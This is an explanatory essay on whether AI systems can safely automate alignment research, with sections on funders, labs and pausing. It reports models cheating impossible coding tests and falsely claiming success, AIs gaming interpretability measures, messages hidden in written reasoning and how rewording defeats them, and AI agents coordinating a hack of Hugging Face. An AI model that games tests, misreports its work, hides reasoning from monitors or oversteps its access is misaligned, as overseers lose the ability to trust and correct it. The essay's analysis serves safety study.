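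Human researchers make errors of both kinds, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for instance, which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model share weights and training, produce far more work than people can read closely, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow. The paper cites findings that, on impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch most errors like these, and the paper has no experiment measuring how often reviewers would miss subtler ones.

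Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, argues in a comment that nobody can separate the fuzzy judgements and check only those. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. Human science copes with poor individual judgement because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and a field in which one model did all the research would lose that protection.

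Science also corrects itself over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiment and then relativity led physicists to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers may not get a second attempt, because a mistaken assessment can lead straight to deployment. This is less of a worry for early generations of AI systems, whose failures people could survive and learn from, than for the first system able to cause a catastrophe.

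They see two possible remedies, both incomplete. Developers could train agents on tasks that are easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill extends to designing better tests. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training won't help. Or they could use scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AIs debate until the dispute comes down to a single point. Experts will still disagree about some of those points, and there is currently no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another.

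### Whether experiments can improve judgement

Carlsmith is more hopeful. People can evaluate empirical alignment research as they do ordinary science, by whether ideas fit data and make predictions. They can evaluate conceptual research, such as devising an overall strategy or working out new ways a system could be dangerous, only by thinking and arguing, and their record in comparable fields like philosophy and futurism is weak. But Carlsmith expects that building a good automated researcher will mostly take empirical work. Large numbers of automated empirical researchers could then test methods for supervising the conceptual work.

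Several of these tests are concrete. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach them with the model's help. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which forms of AI assistance help readers spot them. They could also ask models to forecast events that happened after their training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues likewise recommend tests on finished research that the model has not seen, so the two sides agree on much of what to do next. But people can only plant the kinds of mistake they can think of, and the Institute's paper is largely about the other kinds.

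Carlsmith also concedes that a safety case, which combines varied evidence into one judgement of risk, is partly conceptual. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement, whereas revenue ultimately tests capabilities research, so alignment research may continue to get worse feedback however hard people work on it.

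Lermen doubts that the AI researchers would have a well-defined job, because people haven't agreed on what to ask them to do. Interpretability is the best candidate, but AIs can game the existing measures of a good explanation, and detecting that a system is plotting is not enough to know how to build one that isn't. The commenter who made the threefold guess dismissed several of Lermen's other arguments but thought this one was strong. Carlsmith's experiments are a partial answer because developers could assign them now, but they leave the later conceptual work unspecified.

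Lermen's other objection is that alignment may be like digging through sand and hitting bedrock. The sand is the problems that yield to steady effort, and AI labour could clear any amount of it. The bedrock is the problems that need breakthroughs far beyond human ability, and Lermen suspects that guaranteeing an AI will accept correction is one of them. Nobody knows whether alignment includes any such problems. The lack of human progress so far is weak evidence that it does, because ten thousand tireless AI researchers might find an idea that today's small field has missed. If such problems do exist, Carlsmith thinks automated research would still be useful for producing evidence of the danger, which could persuade people to hold back.

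### The homework dispute

Critics often reduce these objections to the slogan that automating safety research is like having the AI do your homework. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the comparison in TIME in 2023 to attack OpenAI's plans. Cirstea calls this and other MIRI slogans "very lazy" and probably harmful, and wishes people would stop spreading them. Cirstea also thinks MIRI's view that advanced AI will single-mindedly pursue goals becomes less credible each time capabilities rise without a proportional rise in severe misalignment.

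Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the slogan in a passage of their book quoted in the essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. They write that a "merely human-level AI wouldn't be able to solve the problem either". An AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. The essay replies that the plan needs only agents that people can trust with year-long research tasks. According to the essay, a thousand of them might together outdo any genius, but there is no reason why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher should suddenly want power.

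Critics of the essay said it assumed what was in dispute. One cited an early experiment in which human graders rewarded a simulated hand that only appeared to hold a ball, and expected AIs to learn in the same way to produce alignment plans that only look right. Cirstea's point about the mild behaviour of current systems bears on whether a useful AI researcher has to be dangerous. It doesn't address this worry, because a teacher can mark homework only by knowing or recognising the right answer. The homework slogan therefore fits some forms of delegation better than others. In Anthropic's studies, people set the problems and built the scoring, so they could mark most of the work. They would have far less to check the work against if they asked automated researchers to decide whether the next generation of AI was safe.

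## What Cirstea asks of funders and labs

Cirstea has asked more of funders than of AI companies. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cirstea argued that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety, was spending far too slowly. The organisation mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Cirstea estimated from a brief look at its recent grants that it had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, which would mean at most $300 million a year for AI.

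Cirstea assumed that Open Philanthropy could eventually spend more than $20 billion, so $150 million was less than 1% of the total. Even at $300 million a year, $20 billion would last about 67 years, ignoring investment returns. Yet Cirstea had the impression that well-informed forecasters often expected transformative AI within ten years, and many of them within five. Cirstea suggested planning for scenarios in which Open Philanthropy spends its whole AI budget in five to ten years. Cirstea thought automated safety research could absorb far more money, as could recruiting new researchers and independent research without mentors. Cirstea acknowledged a possible bias from career prospects that depended partly on this funding.

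The estimate was roughly accurate at the time, but spending has since grown about sixfold. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The funder expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Other donors are growing too, and the 2026 estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total about $1.8 billion across nine funders, though some of that money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

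Coefficient Giving now gives much the same reason as Cirstea did, that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects many new donors and wants organisations ready to use their money. This second reason applies beyond AI. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion over three years to global health charities chosen by the evaluator GiveWell. Waiting also carries a financial risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that major safety donors have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash in AI companies' value could shrink their budgets. One person Chen consulted replied that safety funding would matter much less if that happened.

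### Commitments and grantmakers

In November 2024, Cirstea complained that many people in AI safety ask labs for if-then commitments but never ask funders for them. In such a commitment, a lab promises to take certain precautions if its models reach a set level of danger. Cirstea wanted funders to say what evidence would make them spend faster, and by how much. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that labs are developing a technology that could kill everyone, while a funder whose research goes badly has mostly wasted its own money. He concluded that the two should face different demands for transparency.

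Habryka's reply justifies stricter rules for labs, but a funder's commitment could still be useful. People deciding whether to start an ambitious project would know in advance that funding would be available if it worked. But a fixed trigger might require a funder to spend when it has no good projects to support.

Cirstea expected safety researchers to learn mostly from people automating capabilities research and other fields, but wanted them to get some practice of their own and start building the infrastructure for automated safety research at scale. Cirstea thought the main obstacle to this infrastructure was a shortage of grantmaking and funding capacity. Grantmaking capacity matters because funders need people who can judge proposals. Expecting safety researchers to learn mostly from others is in tension with differential acceleration, because if they wait to copy capabilities researchers,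 they will usually get each tool later.

Coefficient Giving agrees about the shortage. In May 2026, its hiring appeal *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimated that a new recruit would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One commenter doubted that staff were the real limit, and named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that some of these gaps fell below its bar for cost-effectiveness and others were waiting for staff to investigate them. It also said that finding founders for new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing old grants. The funder has since cut some of the delay, approving $10 million for a mathematician's new safety institute 12 days after the first conversation.

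### Hundred-million-dollar grants

In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, proposes something close to an if-then commitment for individual projects. A funder would start by providing about $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing. The funder and the researchers would agree beforehand on a measure of safety and on what results would justify more money. If the measure rose convincingly with spending, the funder would quickly provide another $14 million. If it kept rising with little sign of diminishing returns, the funder would make a third grant of $108 million, perhaps only months later.

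Hobbhahn thinks the best candidates are automated searches for bad behaviour and systems that monitor other AIs, where researchers can pit attacking and defending agents against each other and count the successes. Apollo is building a monitoring product, so it could benefit from such grants. Hobbhahn is less sure how to spend the money on conceptual alignment research, because current models seem to produce an answer without putting much work into making it good.

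The plan works only if the safety measure stays meaningful as spending grows. One of Hobbhahn's examples is the number of seriously misaligned "features", or internal concepts, that researchers find in a model. A commenter objected that even an aligned model needs a concept of terrible behaviour in order to recognise it, so a high count might be a poor indicator of danger. Hobbhahn accepts that all such measures might fail and says that if they do, funders should stop the programme. But someone would have to notice the failure, and the prospect of another grant adds to the pressure to overlook it.

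There may also be too few suitable problems. The weak-to-strong study cost Anthropic about $18,000, so $100 million would pay for more than 5,500 projects of that size. Few safety problems have a score that could guide that many projects, and it might be better to spend much of the money on designing evaluations first.

Another commenter warned that grantmakers who work on automation have less time for other grants. Very large grants could ease this problem, since grantmakers could move as much money with one investigation as with dozens of ordinary ones. They would save time mostly in the third stage, after experts had spent time checking the first two.

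Spillover into capabilities is harder to avoid. Hobbhahn requires grant recipients to publish enough detail for others to replicate their methods. But he advises those doing conceptual research to be careful about publishing, since better reasoning on vague problems would also help capabilities researchers. A grant could not fully satisfy both demands. Hobbhahn argues that companies will need this kind of automation anyway, and that some gains will be specific to safety.

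Coefficient Giving has since made a grant of this size, though on different terms. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the alignment organisation receives $108 million outright and up to $52 million more depending on its hiring and need for computing. Under its earlier name, Sequent, it said it would invest heavily in automation, guided by theory, because a proof is a better filter for automated work than many experiments. The grant addresses Cirstea's complaint about scale but does not test Hobbhahn's staged approach, since most of the money came without a demonstration that results improve with spending.

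### An organisation outside the labs

Jacques Thibodeau, an independent safety researcher, wrote that he, Ronak Mehta and Cirstea had been pushing for automated safety research, including by building an organisation around it. The public pitch for that organisation, Coordinal Research, lists only Mehta and Thibodeau as the team. Cirstea supported the effort, but there is no sign that he had a formal role there. The founders planned a system that would take a research plan, write the code, run the experiments and report the results. They intended to keep the system private and publish only its findings, to limit how much it helped capabilities research.

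Thibodeau argued for doing this work outside the labs because an independent group could serve every safety organisation, while labs would probably put less effort into automating other people's projects. He also thought good supporting software could make current models as useful for research as the next generation. The case for working inside a lab is that its staff have the newest models, much more computing power and experienced engineers.

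Coordinal had trouble raising money from the start. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, turned it down because it had applied as a company, though the founders had told the fund two weeks earlier that they were becoming a nonprofit. Mehta later announced that Coordinal would be a company after all, and that the $125,062 raised through the funding platform Manifund would become an investment. Thibodeau left in October 2025. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing a lack of research experience, and Mehta wound the project down.

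Mehta had spent about $30,000 in early 2026 improving the system's results on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks. In a month its average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches a reference solution. This was Coordinal's clearest technical success, but RE-Bench mostly measures the skills that capabilities researchers need, and the user-facing product confused the friend who tried it. Mehta concluded that labs build most such tools by default and faster than outsiders can, and that grants too small for the job may only prolong the attempt. One failed start-up with so little money is weak evidence against outside organisations in general, but it supports Cirstea's expectation that the safety community will mostly use tools built by others.

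### Requests to labs

Neither the 2023 proposal nor Cirstea's collected comments explicitly call on labs to reserve a share of their computing power for safety. OpenAI's 20% pledge was voluntary. The seven-factor forecast that put capabilities first does call for such commitments, and suggests that a company use each new model only for safety research for a month before applying it to capabilities. Labs can also fund outside researchers, as OpenAI did by contributing £5.6 million to the £27 million alignment fund run by UK AISI, the government institute that warned about honest errors in automated research.

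Cirstea asks labs to test models under the conditions in which people will use them, and to keep models' written reasoning legible so that people can see how the models reach an answer. Cirstea argues that current models are poor at chaining several facts together without writing the steps down, and that labs should keep the written steps even if hidden reasoning becomes more efficient. Labs could also filter facts about deception out of the training data, so that a model would have to work them out, preferably in writing that people can read.

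Habryka disagreed, pointing out that models already solve difficult problems when forced to answer immediately, and predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful as capabilities improved. Trying too hard to keep that reasoning readable is also risky. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected when the Chinese company DeepSeek penalised a model for switching languages in its reasoning, because training reasoning to look a certain way makes it worse evidence of how the model thinks.

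Kokotajlo's alternative is to have a second, smaller model reword each step of the first model's reasoning, which would destroy messages hidden in the phrasing. When Cirstea asked about the cost, Kokotajlo guessed that a model a tenth the size, producing three rewordings of each step, would add 30% to the computing bill, and that one a hundredth the size would add 3%. A lab could probably afford the smaller one, but it would have to reword accurately. Rewording also cannot reveal reasoning that the first model never writes down.

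### When to pause

Cirstea would pause AI development only after AI has made prosaic safety research about ten times faster, and thinks this is possible while adding no more than 1% existential risk a year. A two-year pause would then produce as much safety work as 20 years at the old pace, provided the existing AI systems keep doing the research. If reaching that point takes three years, Cirstea's figure implies about 3% added risk. Waiting is worthwhile if the extra research reduces the later danger by more than that.

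The 1% figure has little support. In an undated comment, Cirstea was encouraged that systems were getting closer to automating safety research without showing very dangerous capabilities or the prerequisites for scheming. That is a reason to think the risk was low, but it doesn't justify a specific number, and it is weaker now. In its hiring appeal, Coefficient Giving describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither case refutes the 1% figure, but models useful for research clearly now have dangerous capabilities as well.

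The same models also speed up capabilities research during the wait. Suppose a catastrophic system is four years away at the old pace and safety research needs three years to become ten times faster. If capabilities research runs at twice its old speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the dangerous system arrives after two years and the pause comes too late. Without a similar estimate for safety research, nobody could tell when to start the pause. The limits on human checking might also prevent safety research from becoming ten times faster.

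A late pause also needs governments or companies to agree, and Cirstea is not optimistic about global coordination, especially on long pauses or a complete shutdown. Cirstea works on automated safety research largely for this reason, along with short timelines and personal fit. Cirstea thinks fear of conflict between countries is a more convincing argument for a pause than fear of losing control of AI. After a frightening accident or demonstration, a coalition might press the United States or China to stop building large data centres, and threaten sanctions or even military strikes if it refused. A commenter replied that the US government might respond by advancing faster and hiding its progress. Cirstea suspected that large data centres would be hard to hide from countries watching closely.

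In another undated comment, Cirstea asks when effective altruists will discuss whether helping "the current US admin" get access to human-level AI, especially exclusive access, might be very harmful. Cirstea thinks that if the first such systems are not badly misaligned, it matters enormously who builds them and how the builders use them. This complicates the case for automating safety research inside American labs, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to whoever gives the instructions.
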